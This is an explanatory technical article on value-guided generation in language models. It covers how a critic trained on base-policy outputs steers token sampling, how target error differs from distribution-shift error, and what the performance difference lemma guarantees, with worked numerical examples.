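# When a critic trained on one policy steers another: off-policy error in value-guided generation

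## How a critic steers a generating model

Value-guided generation steers a generative model, usually a language model, while it produces an output. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. A second learned model, the critic, predicts how good the finished output is likely to be if each candidate token is chosen, and the sampling procedure shifts probability towards the candidates with higher predictions. The language model's weights don't change, so developers can strengthen or drop the steering from one request to the next. They can also steer a model whose weights they don't have, provided they can read its token probabilities.

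Critics usually learn from outputs that the language model generated without guidance. Once a critic steers the model, the way it generates outputs changes, but the critic's predictions still describe unguided generation. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem well before it arose in language models, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field, which studies how to learn sequences of choices from rewards.

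### Text as a sequence of choices

The standard formulation, which *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) still uses, treats text generation as a series of decisions. The state s, also called the prefix, is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action a is the next token. Each action deterministically appends its token to the prefix, and generation stops at an end marker or a length limit.

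A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, so a language model is a policy. The unmodified model is the base policy, π0, and steering it with a critic produces the guided policy, π1. The reward is a number attached to the finished output, such as 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. In most of this work, there is no reward before the end. A rollout is one complete output sampled from a policy, either from the start or from a given prefix.

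Two functions relate the final reward to the choices made during generation. V(s) is the mean reward a policy gets when it completes the prefix s. Q(s,a) is the mean reward if the policy first takes action a from s and then continues as usual. Both depend on which policy completes the prefix. Unless stated otherwise, V and Q here refer to the base policy, and V is then called the base-model value. If the reward is either 0 or 1, V(s) is the probability that the base policy succeeds from s.

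For text, Q(s,a) equals V of the prefix with a appended, because appending a token has only one possible result. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) relies on this equality. The equality lets a critic that scores prefixes also compare next tokens, since the score of the prefix with a candidate appended is that candidate's Q. This requires one extra evaluation per candidate, so most systems score only the few most likely candidates.

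Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, measured how much the choice of a single token affects a model's chance of reaching the correct answer. They took 500 partial solutions to maths problems by a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, each stopped where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token. They separately appended each candidate token with a probability of at least 1% and sampled 128 completions for each. The success rate was 7.3 percentage points higher with the best candidate than with the worst on average, and 14.1 points higher at the 90th percentile. A success rate estimated from 128 samples has a standard error of up to 4.4 points, so sampling noise accounts for part of that gap and the true differences are probably smaller.

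### Fitting the critic

Those measurements took 347,520 rollouts. Repeating them at every token of every output is impractical, so people usually train a network to predict the result. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes regression on Monte Carlo rollouts as a popular way to train process verifiers, which are critics that score partial solutions. This method samples an output from the base policy, computes its reward R, and makes every prefix of that output a training example labelled R. It then trains the critic to minimise the squared difference between prediction and label. A 500-token solution that ends in the right answer yields 500 examples, all labelled 1.

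It may look odd to give the opening words of a solution the label "correct" because one particular continuation happened to work out. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) makes this objection: the value of a prefix is an average over continuations, while the label records only one of them. The objection is right about the noise in each label. It does not show that the regression aims at the wrong number. For a fixed prefix and a prediction v,

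E[(v − R)²] = (v − E[R])² + Var(R).

The variance term does not depend on v, so the prediction with the lowest expected error is E[R], the base-model value. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) prove this for a finite sample in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. If a prefix appears in eight sampled solutions and five of them are correct, the best prediction for it is 5/8.

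In real data, a long prefix usually appears only once, so the network averages across prefixes it treats as similar. The critic's accuracy therefore depends on which prefixes the training set contains, as well as how many.

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had four models of different sizes write solution prefixes, which they call roll-ins, and had the smallest model complete them from random points. This produced 56 labelled completions per problem and, after filtering, a dataset of 2.5 million. Their critic predicts how often the smallest model will finish correctly, whichever model wrote the prefix. They trained it as a classifier, using cross-entropy instead of squared error. Both losses have the same ideal solution when the reward is 0 or 1. Han and colleagues used temporal-difference learning, where the label for a prefix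 depends partly on the critic's own predictions for later prefixes. With ideal training, this also leads to the base-model value.

### The tilting rule

Given a critic, the most common way to steer is to multiply each base probability by an exponential function of the score and rescale so that the results sum to one:

π1(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) / Z(s), where Z(s) is the sum of π0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/η) over all tokens.

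The temperature η sets how strongly the critic steers the model. A high η barely changes the base policy, while a low η puts nearly all the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Many papers write β or λ for 1/η, so a larger value means stronger steering. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) presents this form as common to token-level methods, which differ mainly in what they use as the score.

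The exponential comes from a trade-off between reward and distance from the base policy. The measure of distance is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average under the guided policy of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(π1‖π0) = sum over a of π1(a|s) log(π1(a|s)/π0(a|s)).

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and swapping the two policies generally changes its value. Suppose a designer wants the next-token policy π with the largest mean Q after a charge of η for each unit of KL divergence from π0. Substituting the definition of π1 gives

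E_π[Q] − η KL(π‖π0) = η log Z(s) − η KL(π‖π1).

The first term on the right does not involve π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π1, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) state this as their main theorem on the rule in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The theorem covers the choice of one token. For the same trade-off over complete outputs, the right score is the soft value, which is η times the logarithm of the mean of exp(reward/η) over base-policy completions.

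To illustrate the rule, suppose three tokens are possible and their values differ by about as much as those Yang and colleagues measured.

| Token | Base probability | Q | Probability at η = 0.1 | Probability at η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

At η = 0.1, the factor relative to A is exp(0.04/0.1), about 1.49, for B and exp(0.07/0.1), about 2.01, for C. Multiplying the base probabilities by these factors gives weights of 0.600, 0.448 and 0.201, and dividing by their sum, 1.249, gives the probabilities in the table. At η = 0.02, the factors are 7.4 and 33.1, and C goes from the least likely token to the most likely. If the base policy writes everything after this token, the chance of success rises from 51.9% with no steering to 52.6% at η = 0.1 and 55.2% at η = 0.02. The KL divergence from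 the base policy is 0.03 at η = 0.1 and 0.80 at η = 0.02.

One gentle push buys less than a percentage point. Steering at that strength has to earn its keep by repetition over many tokens.

The rule depends only on differences between scores. If the critic overrates all three tokens by the same amount, their probabilities don't change. If it overrates C alone by two points, the weight of C grows by a factor of 1.22 at η = 0.1 and 2.72 at η = 0.02. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) gives this amplification as a reason to replace the exponential with a simple cut-off and reject tokens that score below it.

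### Other ways to use the same critic

A developer can also have the base policy write N complete outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which is called reranking or best-of-N. This method doesn't change how the policy generates each output, but it requires N complete outputs for each one the user sees.

Blockwise selection applies the same idea to shorter stretches of text. The base policy writes several continuations of a fixed length, the highest-scoring one is added to the prefix, and the process repeats. Mudgal and colleagues used this method to match the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples per step.

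Beam search extends several partial outputs at once, each in more than one way, and keeps the few that score highest. Wang and colleagues got their best results from a beam search over blocks of 4,096 tokens, with two continuations for each partial output.

### On-policy and off-policy

A method is on-policy when its data come from the policy it evaluates or improves, and off-policy when they come from a different one. Training a critic on rollouts of π0 to predict how well π0 will do is on-policy, but using the same critic, unchanged, to predict how well π1 will do is off-policy.

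Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for training chat models on human preferences, limits the mismatch by updating the critic and the policy together. Developers usually discard the critic when training ends. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide a tree search over the trained policy's outputs, partly because it had learned to predict returns for that policy. Value-guided generation from a frozen base model does not update the critic and the policy together.

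### From attribute control to general rewards

The method began as a way to give text a chosen attribute, such as a topic or a formal tone. An earlier system, PPLM (Plug and Play Language Model, 2019), used an attribute classifier to adjust the language model's internal activations during generation, based only on the immediate continuation. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained a classifier on prefixes to predict whether the finished text would have the attribute, then multiplied the base probabilities by the predicted probability. This is the tilting rule with the logarithm of the predicted probability as the score and η = 1.

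In one test the system had to complete a Shakespearean couplet so that it had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. GPT-2 Medium alone never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and the guided model succeeded 44% of the time. The training data, 10 million samples from GPT-2, contained essentially no correct couplets, so Yang and Klein used separate predictors for metre, rhyme and sentence ending, each of which could learn from ordinary text. Guidance made the text less fluent, lowering an automatic grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44.

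In 2023, Mudgal and colleagues replaced the attribute with an arbitrary numerical reward and treated the problem as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10 over the whole output, because above that the steered model showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward.

Han and colleagues followed in 2024 with Value Augmented Sampling. They argued that a critic of the base model should be enough because the base model needs only a small change, so the critic doesn't need repeated retraining as the policy moves. On summarisation and chat, their method roughly matched the best of 128 complete outputs with at most a sixth of the computation. These results make the assumption plausible for those tasks and steering strengths, but they don't establish how small the change has to be.

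The approach is now used well beyond style. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists classifier-guided systems for reducing toxicity and resisting jailbreaks, and *Guided Action Flow* (2026) uses a critic to correct a robot policy's movements without changing the policy's weights. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) steer the written reasoning of a driving model. They trained their critic on 49,303 reasoning traces from the unsteered model, and it intervenes only where it predicts that the trace will probably turn out wrong. Steering raised the share of traces that an AI judge marked correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. In simulation, it also reduced the collision rate, which doesn't depend on the judge, by 30.4% on the clips where the unsteered model strayed furthest from the reference route.

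Yet this critic estimates the chance of a correct trace if the unsteered model writes the rest. After an intervention, later tokens may be steered too. Steering also favours prefixes that the base model seldom writes, and *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) argues that a critic fitted only to base-model outputs is inaccurate on such text. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, likewise warn that accuracy on the base model's outputs does not guarantee accuracy on the outputs that arise during steering. This leaves open how useful the critic's scores are once the model is steered.

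## Two errors: the wrong quantity and the wrong data

Steering can fail because the critic predicts a different quantity from the one the steering rule requires, or because the critic's training data contain too little of the text that steering produces. Either error can occur alone, and fixing one may not help with the other.

### Definitions

Let f(s,a) be the critic's score for adding token a to prefix s. Let T(s,a) be the score that its training would produce with unlimited data and a perfect fit, and let G(s,a) be the score that the steering rule needs. Then

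f − G = (f − T) + (T − G).

The difference T − G is the target error. For a critic fitted to base-policy rollouts, T is the base policy's Q. G depends on the goal and on which process generates the rest of the output. If the base policy generates everything after a, G is also the base policy's Q, and the target error is zero. If steering continues, and the designer wants the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence over complete outputs, G is the soft value, which is higher than the mean reward whenever the base policy's completions differ in reward, because continued steering can favour those with higher reward.

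The difference f − T is the fitting error, e. Developers usually estimate it on held-out outputs from the base policy. Let d0 and d1 be the frequencies with which the base and guided policies produce each pair (s,a). The shift error is the increase in the mean squared fitting error when d1 replaces d0:

shift error = E_d1[e²] − E_d0[e²] = Cov_d0(w, e²), where w = d1/d0.

The second equality holds because the density ratio w averages to one under d0. The covariance is positive when the critic is less accurate on the pairs that steering makes more common. A critic that is equally inaccurate everywhere has a fitting error but no shift error.

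The density ratio is a product:

w(s,a) = [d1(s)/d0(s)] × [π1(a|s)/π0(a|s)].

The ratio of prefix frequencies accounts for new prefixes, those that steering reaches more often than the base policy does. The ratio of token probabilities measures selection, which is how much the rule raises or lowers each candidate's probability at a given prefix.

### Each error without the other

Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a perfect critic steers badly. The base policy first turns left or right. Every output on the left earns 0.1. On the right, the base policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its mean reward there is 0.05. The critic correctly scores left above right. But a process that keeps steering after a right turn can earn 1 almost every time.

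Suppose the base policy takes each turn half the time, which gives a mean reward of 0.075 without steering. Steering both choices with the exact Q raises the mean to 0.44 at η = 0.1. At η = 0.01, more than 99% of outputs go left and the mean drops to 0.11. At η = 0.1, the right turn has a soft value of 0.70, compared with a Q of 0.05, and steering with soft values raises the mean to 0.997. The critic is exact at every prefix, so all of the shortfall comes from target error. Steering with an exact base-model critic never lowers the mean reward below its unsteered level, but here reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 loses most of the gain.

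Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example of the opposite kind. Each output is 40 binary tokens, and the base policy chooses each token by a fair coin toss. Every output has a weight, and the goal is to sample outputs in proportion to base probability times weight. The right steering rule multiplies each token's base probability by the mean weight of the base policy's completions after that token, so a critic fitted to base rollouts has the right target. The weight is zero unless the first 20 tokens are all 0. If they are, the weight is about one millionth, plus 1 if the last 20 tokens match a fixed code. Ideal sampling would produce the coded output just over half the time.

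Suppose the critic is exact for the first 20 tokens but has not learned the code. Under the base policy, the average ratio of the true score to the critic's score exceeds 1 by at most one part in a million, because the base policy writes 20 zeros in only about one in a million outputs. The critic would therefore look nearly perfect in a test on base-policy outputs. But the guided policy always writes the 20 zeros, and the next token of the code then has three times the true score of the alternative. The critic scores the two equally, so the guided policy finds the code only about once in a million attempts.

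A critic can also be poor when neither error is present. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) held an 8-billion-parameter model fixed and trained critics to predict its success on maths problems. They estimated the true values by sampling continuations at several points in each response, then checked whether each critic predicted the direction of change from one point to the next. Standard critics were right 50.5% to 50.7% of the time, and the paper's proposed critic 52.7%. Noise in the sampled values pulls these figures towards 50%, but restricting the test to clearer changes raised them only to about 51% and 54%. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes a similar failure, "value flattening", in which a critic's predictions stay nearly level through a response while the sampled values change sharply. Steering relies on differences between similar prefixes, so this ordinary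 fitting error could make it fail before any distribution shift occurs.

### Four ways to use a critic

The errors that matter depend on how much of the output the critic controls.

| Use of the critic | Target error | New prefixes | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking complete base-policy outputs | No | No | Yes |
| Steering only the first token | No | No | Yes |
| Steering every token | Usually | Yes | Yes |
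| Steering with a critic refitted to guided outputs | Depends on which policy finished the training outputs | Fewer | Yes |

Reranking scores finished outputs, so the correct score for an output is its reward, whichever policy produced it. The candidates come from the base policy, as did the training data. Keeping the best of N samples can make an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base policy, because the chance that it appears among the N samples is at most N times its base probability.

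Selecting the highest-scoring output still leads to overestimation. If eight outputs are equally good and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest score is too high by 1.42σ on average, even though the eight scores together are unbiased. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) traces losses in beam search to this overestimation. Whether more candidates help depends on the noise in the score. Widening the beam from one to four lowered a Llama model's accuracy by 5.4 points when the score was perplexity, a measure of how well the model itself predicts the text, but raised it by 6.2 points when the score came from a process verifier. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove that as step-by-step search goes deeper, prefixes that cannot lead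 to a right answer become more likely to receive a misleadingly high score.

Even so, reranking can be a good use of a critic. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Zhou and colleagues raised a Llama 3 model's accuracy from 69.1% to 78.4% by using a critic to steer every token. Using the same critic to pick the best of eight unguided outputs gave 85.9%, and picking from eight guided outputs gave 86.0%. Steering therefore added almost nothing once the critic could choose among eight finished answers. These figures don't allow a fair comparison between steering alone and reranking, because eight outputs take far more compute than one.

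In the worked example of tokens A, B and C, the critic steers only the first token. The base policy finishes the output, so its Q is exactly the right score. The critic is used only at the prompt, so it is never applied to later prefixes, which may be unusual for the base policy. Selection can still favour a token whose value the critic overestimates, especially a rare token with few training examples.

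Steering every token causes both errors, but the target error shrinks over the course of the output while the data error grows. At the first token, guidance has not yet produced any new prefixes, but the guided policy still has nearly the whole output to write, so the target error can be large. At the last token, the correct score is the reward, so there is no target error, but every earlier choice has helped to produce the prefix. Bad choices early in the output therefore suggest a problem with the target, while bad choices near the end suggest a problem with the data.

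Earlier work found that, for a single choice, a cautious selection method can succeed even if the critic is only known to have a low mean squared error on base-policy outputs. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get a comparable guarantee over many choices from such a critic unless the algorithm can also check the true reward.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) provides some direct evidence that critics get worse on unfamiliar text. It tested process verifiers on solutions from several models and found that they became less accurate and more uncertain on steps unlike their training data. One verifier scored an incorrect unfamiliar step 0.85 and a correct familiar step 0.76. The unfamiliar steps came from different models, though, so the experiment doesn't measure how much steering a single model would lower the verifier's accuracy.

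Refitting the critic to guided outputs adds the missing prefixes, but its effect on the target depends on which policy finishes those outputs. Zhou and colleagues have the guided policy write the beginning and the base policy write the rest, which leaves T unchanged. They correct the target separately by steering with the soft value. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* has the guided policy write the whole output, so T becomes that policy's own mean reward. Steering with the refitted critic then produces a third policy, and both errors can return in smaller form.

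### Errors with other causes

If a faulty reward model gives high rewards to bad outputs, a critic with no target error and no shift error would steer efficiently towards them. The reward would then rise while an independent measure of quality fell. If the reward itself doesn't rise, the critic or the steering rule is more likely at fault. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a case where the reward didn't rise. Steering with a base-model critic lowered the reward under one reward model, so the researchers rescored the same outputs with another and retrained the critic. The best setting then gained 0.06, which they could not distinguish from noise. Replacing the reward model was not enough, but the test does not show whether the cause was the target, the data or fitting error.

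Critic lag occurs in actor-critic training, such as PPO, where the policy and critic are updated together. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) contrasts the reward model, which stays fixed, with the critic, which has to track the return of a changing policy. A lagging critic describes a slightly older policy. Developers can reduce this gap by training the critic faster, but a frozen critic never catches up with the guided policy. *T1* (2026), a system for training agents that work in a computer terminal, starts with a warm-up run, keeps only the critic from it, and gives the critic a learning rate 15 times the policy's. In one set of runs, raising that ratio from 10 to 20 lifted the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess. The −39 probably reflects a critic that had barely learned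 anything, as well as lag.

Numerical mismatch arises because reinforcement learning systems often generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token under identical weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the differences were small on average but reached 1.0, the largest possible, for a few tokens. These differences bias the policy updates and are unrelated to a critic's predictions. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends a number format with finer precision, which would not change target error or shift error.

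Research on this mismatch has also used one name for two causes. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split the mismatch exactly into numerical discrepancy and policy lag, the effect of generating text with outdated weights. They tested a correction that subtracts the average update direction at each prefix. With a low-precision text generator, a small model trained with this correction reached 46.5% accuracy on arithmetic puzzles, the same as with matched software. With outdated weights it reached only 12.2%, while a method that also reweighted each token reached 32.0%.

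Shift error most closely resembles the compounding mistakes of imitation learning. A learner copies an expert's actions, makes a small mistake, arrives in a situation that the expert's data don't cover, and makes a larger mistake. Steering also changes the inputs that the learned model has to handle, but deliberately, and even a perfect critic moves the guided policy away from the critic's training data. Imitation has no real counterpart to target error, because the expert's action in a given situation is the right label whoever acts next. DAgger, a standard remedy for compounding mistakes from 2011, has the expert label the situations that the learner reaches, and Zhou and colleagues modelled their data collection on it.

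### One name for both errors

Papers on guided generation often confuse the two errors. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* attributes the weakness of earlier methods to a "distributional gap", but uses the term for both errors. It first means that those methods use completions from the base policy instead of the optimal policy, which is a target error. A few lines later, it means that the critic is inaccurate on text that the base policy rarely writes, which is a shift error.

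*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "distribution shift" for what is mainly a target error, in which earlier work steered with the base policy's Q where the theory calls for the optimal policy's. To correct this, the method scores each candidate token by the reward of completions from a model already trained towards human preferences. The paper reports up to 1.45 times the average reward of steering with the base policy's Q. However, the method also takes its starting token probabilities from the trained model, so the gain can't all be attributed to the better target.

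Zhou and colleagues treat the two errors separately. Their warning about accuracy during steering is about the data, and they also object that earlier methods use the wrong quantity, a Q that doesn't solve the KL-regularised problem.

The two errors need different fixes. Training on more base-policy outputs reduces fitting error, but in the left-or-right example the critic would still value the right turn at 0.05. Changing the target to the soft value fixes this without new outputs, since the soft value is also an average over base-policy completions. If the reward is 0 or 1, the existing critic is enough, because the soft value can be computed from its predicted chance of success. In the hidden-code example, changing the target would not help, because the critic needs training examples that begin with 20 zeros. Unguided sampling would produce about one of these per million outputs.

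Some experiments change the target and the data together, which makes their results hard to interpret. On a dialogue task, *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1 by refitting the critic to outputs generated entirely by the guided policy. This changed both the critic's prefixes and its target, and the gain could have come from either. Weaker steering also fails to separate the two errors, because it brings the guided policy closer to the base policy and so tends to shrink both.

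A more direct test uses two sets of prefixes, one from base-policy outputs and one from guided outputs. The developer samples many base-policy completions for each prefix and compares the critic's scores with the average rewards. If the critic is much less accurate on the guided prefixes, it has a shift error. The developer can also use the same completions to estimate each prefix's soft value. The gap between the soft value and the average reward is the target error. At low temperatures the estimate becomes unreliable, because a few rare, high-reward completions dominate the soft value and a modest sample may contain none of them.

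## What one step of steering guarantees

If the critic has no fitting error, its score for every token equals the base policy's Q. Steering with this critic cannot push the mean reward on any prompt below the base policy's, even though the guided policy finishes outputs differently. It can still miss the best result by a wide margin, as the left-or-right example showed. The guarantee follows from one identity and one inequality.

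### The performance difference lemma

Let J(π) be the mean reward of policy π on a given prompt, and let V of a finished output be its reward. The advantage of a token, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much higher the base policy's expected reward is from prefix s when the next token is a than when the policy samples that token. The advantage averages zero at every prefix under the base policy's token probabilities.

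Take any output, whichever policy wrote it. Call its successive prefixes s_0 (the prompt), s_1 and so on up to the finished text s_T, which earns reward R. Adding and subtracting the values in between changes nothing:

R = V(s_0) + [V(s_1) − V(s_0)] + [V(s_2) − V(s_1)] + … + [V(s_T) − V(s_(T−1))].

For text, V(s_(t+1)) equals Q(s_t,a_t), so each bracket is the advantage of one token. The same sum works for longer steps, such as the lines of a solution. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 50% of the time from the prompt, 60% after the first line and 40% after the second. If the third line completes a correct answer, the three lines have advantages of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. These add up to 0.5, the difference between the reward of 1 and the starting value of 0.5.

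Averaging over the guided policy's outputs gives the performance difference lemma:

J(π1) − J(π0) = E_π1[sum over t of A(s_t,a_t)].

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for tasks with no fixed end, where a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the weight of later rewards. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, state the version for a fixed number of steps. Their version also allows an environment that responds randomly to each action, in which case the equality holds on average but not for each output. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), which traces the lemma back to work by Howard in 1960, writes it in terms of Q:

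J(π1) − J(π0) = E_π1[sum over t of sum over a of (π1(a|s_t) − π0(a|s_t)) Q(s_t,a)].

In both forms, the prefixes come from the guided policy and the values from the base policy. The lemma is exact however far apart the two policies are. Each token is scored as if the base policy will write the rest of the output, but the guided policy writes it, so the lemma includes a term for each later guided choice.

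### Why an exact critic cannot lower the mean reward

The inner sum in the second formula is the change in mean Q at a single prefix. If that change is never negative, the total can't be negative either, whichever prefixes the guided policy visits.

Let the steering rule multiply each base probability by g(Q(s,a)), where g is any non-negative function that never decreases as Q rises, and then rescale. Draw two tokens a and b independently from the base policy. The differences Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) and g(Q(s,a)) − g(Q(s,b)) can't have opposite signs, so their product is at least zero. The mean of that product over all draws is

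2(E_π0[Q g(Q)] − E_π0[Q] E_π0[g(Q)]) ≥ 0.

Dividing by 2E_π0[g(Q)] gives E_π1[Q] ≥ E_π0[Q] = V(s), which completes the proof. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves the result in this general form for discounted tasks, using the same inequality, Chebyshev's sum inequality.

Besides the exponential rule, the proof covers a cut-off that rejects low-scoring tokens, as long as some token passes. It also covers always choosing the highest-scoring token among those the base policy could generate. The function g may differ from one prefix to the next, so a developer can steer strongly at some prefixes and not at all at others without losing the guarantee.

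For the exponential rule, the size of the gain at each prefix has a simple form. The identity used earlier to derive the tilting rule holds for any next-token policy. Applying it once to π1 and once to π0, then subtracting, gives

E_π1[Q] − V(s) = η [KL(π1‖π0) + KL(π0‖π1)].

In the earlier table of tokens A, B and C, the two divergences at η = 0.02 are 0.80 and 0.86. Their sum times 0.02 is 0.033, which equals the rise from 51.9% to 55.2%. Over a whole output, the KL divergence is the sum of the next-token divergences, averaged over guided prefixes. Steering with an exact critic therefore raises mean reward by at least η for each unit of KL divergence.

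Barua and Khodadadian prove a related bound that holds from every prefix, not only from the prompt. If the guided policy takes over at s, its mean reward exceeds V(s) by at least η log Z(s) − V(s), which is never negative. (In their notation η is the step size, the inverse of the temperature.)

The proof does not cover the common shortcut of scoring only the few most likely tokens. Some systems that do this discard all other tokens, so base probability, not Q, determines which tokens are removed. If the discarded tokens have above-average Q, removing them lowers the mean Q, and steering among the remaining tokens may not make up the loss.

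### Why other guarantees require small steps

This proof holds for any strength of steering, whereas the best-known guarantees in reinforcement learning allow only small changes to a policy. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration mixes a new policy into the old one with a small weight. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits the KL divergence between successive policies.

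These methods allow new policies that improve only on average over the prefixes the old policy visits. A training algorithm can estimate that average from data it already has, but it usually can't compute the average over the new policy's prefixes because the new policy hasn't produced any yet.

Suppose the base policy's first token leads to prefix x with probability 0.9 and to prefix y with probability 0.1. It succeeds 50% of the time from x and 60% from y, so 51% overall. A new policy always goes to y but then succeeds only 30% of the time. Its first choice has an advantage of 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09, and its second, at y, has one of 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. The base policy reaches y only a tenth of the time, so weighting prefixes by how often it reaches them gives 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, an apparent improvement. The new policy always reaches y, so the true change is 0.09 − 0.30 = −0.21, and the success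 rate falls to 30%.

Now follow the new policy with probability α at each choice and the base policy otherwise. The chance of reaching y is 0.1 + 0.9α, and the change in success rate is

0.09α − 0.3α(0.1 + 0.9α) = 0.06α − 0.27α².

The mixture beats the base policy for any α below 0.22. The best choice, α = 0.11, gains a third of a percentage point. Kakade and Langford's bound has the same general form, with a gain proportional to α and a penalty that grows roughly as α² when α is small. They also note that a full step is still safe if the new policy chooses a better action at every state. Tilting by an exact Q meets that condition except at prefixes where all the candidates tie.

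Schulman and colleagues extended the bound from mixtures to any new policy. They measure a step by total variation distance, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. If α is the largest such distance at any state and ε is the largest advantage in absolute value, their penalty is 4εγα²/(1 − γ)². The apparent improvement on old states can't exceed 2αε/(1 − γ), so the bound can guarantee a gain only if α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ). For γ = 0.99, or planning about 100 steps ahead, the step must move less than about half a percent of the probability at every state. In the example of tokens A, B and C, steering moves 12% of the probability at η = 0.1 and 50% at η = 0.02.

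Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty from their theory would make steps very small, so their practical algorithm limits the average KL divergence instead. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) later gave a guarantee for this kind of limit, but the guarantee only bounds how much worse the new policy can be.

The difference comes partly from how the two approaches change a policy. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that affect every prefix, so an update that helps on common prefixes can hurt on rare ones. Tilting sets the probabilities separately at each prefix, so it can improve the policy at one prefix without making it worse at another.

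This reasoning fails when the critic is an estimate, because the theorem of Schulman and colleagues assumes exact advantages. They point out that estimation error makes it almost unavoidable that some states will have a negative expected advantage after an update. Steering can then fail as it did at prefix y, by making a bad choice at a prefix that the guided policy reaches often but the base policy rarely reaches.

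Small steps are useful here because they work with a less accurate critic. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration requires the critic to be accurate on average over the states the current policy visits, counting its worst error across actions at each state. A full step requires accuracy at every state. *Safe Policy Iteration* justifies small updates similarly, on the grounds that one policy's Q can be a good guide to another policy's performance if the two reach similar states.

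Even so, small steps don't restore a full guarantee. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) observes that approximation errors can corrupt updates even with infinite data, and that no version of conservative policy iteration keeps its guarantee at each step when the critic is approximate. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) use the bound from *Constrained Policy Optimization* to justify one-step improvement from a fixed dataset. They then replace the exact Q with an estimate and the theoretical penalty with a tuned one, and present the theory as motivation for the method.

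### What critic errors take away

Let the critic's score be f = Q + e, where e is the fitting error defined earlier. Substituting Q = f − e into the lemma splits the true gain into two parts:

J(π1) − J(π0) = E_π1[sum over t of (E_π1[f] − E_π0[f])] − E_π1[sum over t of (E_π1[e] − E_π0[e])],

where the inner means are over the next token at s_t. The first part is the reported gain, the improvement implied by the critic's own scores. It is never negative, because the proof for Q works equally well for f. The second part is the difference in mean error between the tokens that the guided policy picks and those that the base policy would pick, summed over guided prefixes.

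This second part tends to be positive, because steering favours overrated tokens as well as good ones.

Suppose ten tokens are equally likely and equally good, and the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1. The highest of ten such errors averages 0.154, so a policy that always takes the top-scoring token has a reported gain of about 0.15 and a true gain of zero. Gentler steering, tilting at η = 0.1, has a reported gain of roughly 0.08, and the true gain is still zero. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, taking the top-scoring token at seven such choices in a row brings the reported gain above 1, which is more than any policy could achieve.

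Selecting the top-scoring token is harmless when all tokens have the same Q, but it lowers the true value when the critic is least accurate about the tokens that the base policy is right to avoid. Suppose one token has base probability 0.91 and a Q of 0.6, which the critic scores exactly. Nine rare tokens each have probability 0.01 and a Q of 0.5, and the critic scores them with the same errors as before. The base policy's mean Q is 0.591. In 79% of cases at least one rare token outscores the common one, so a policy that always takes the top-scoring token has a mean Q of 0.521. The reported gain is 0.06, but the critic's mean error is 0.13 higher under this policy than under the base policy, so the true change is −0.07.

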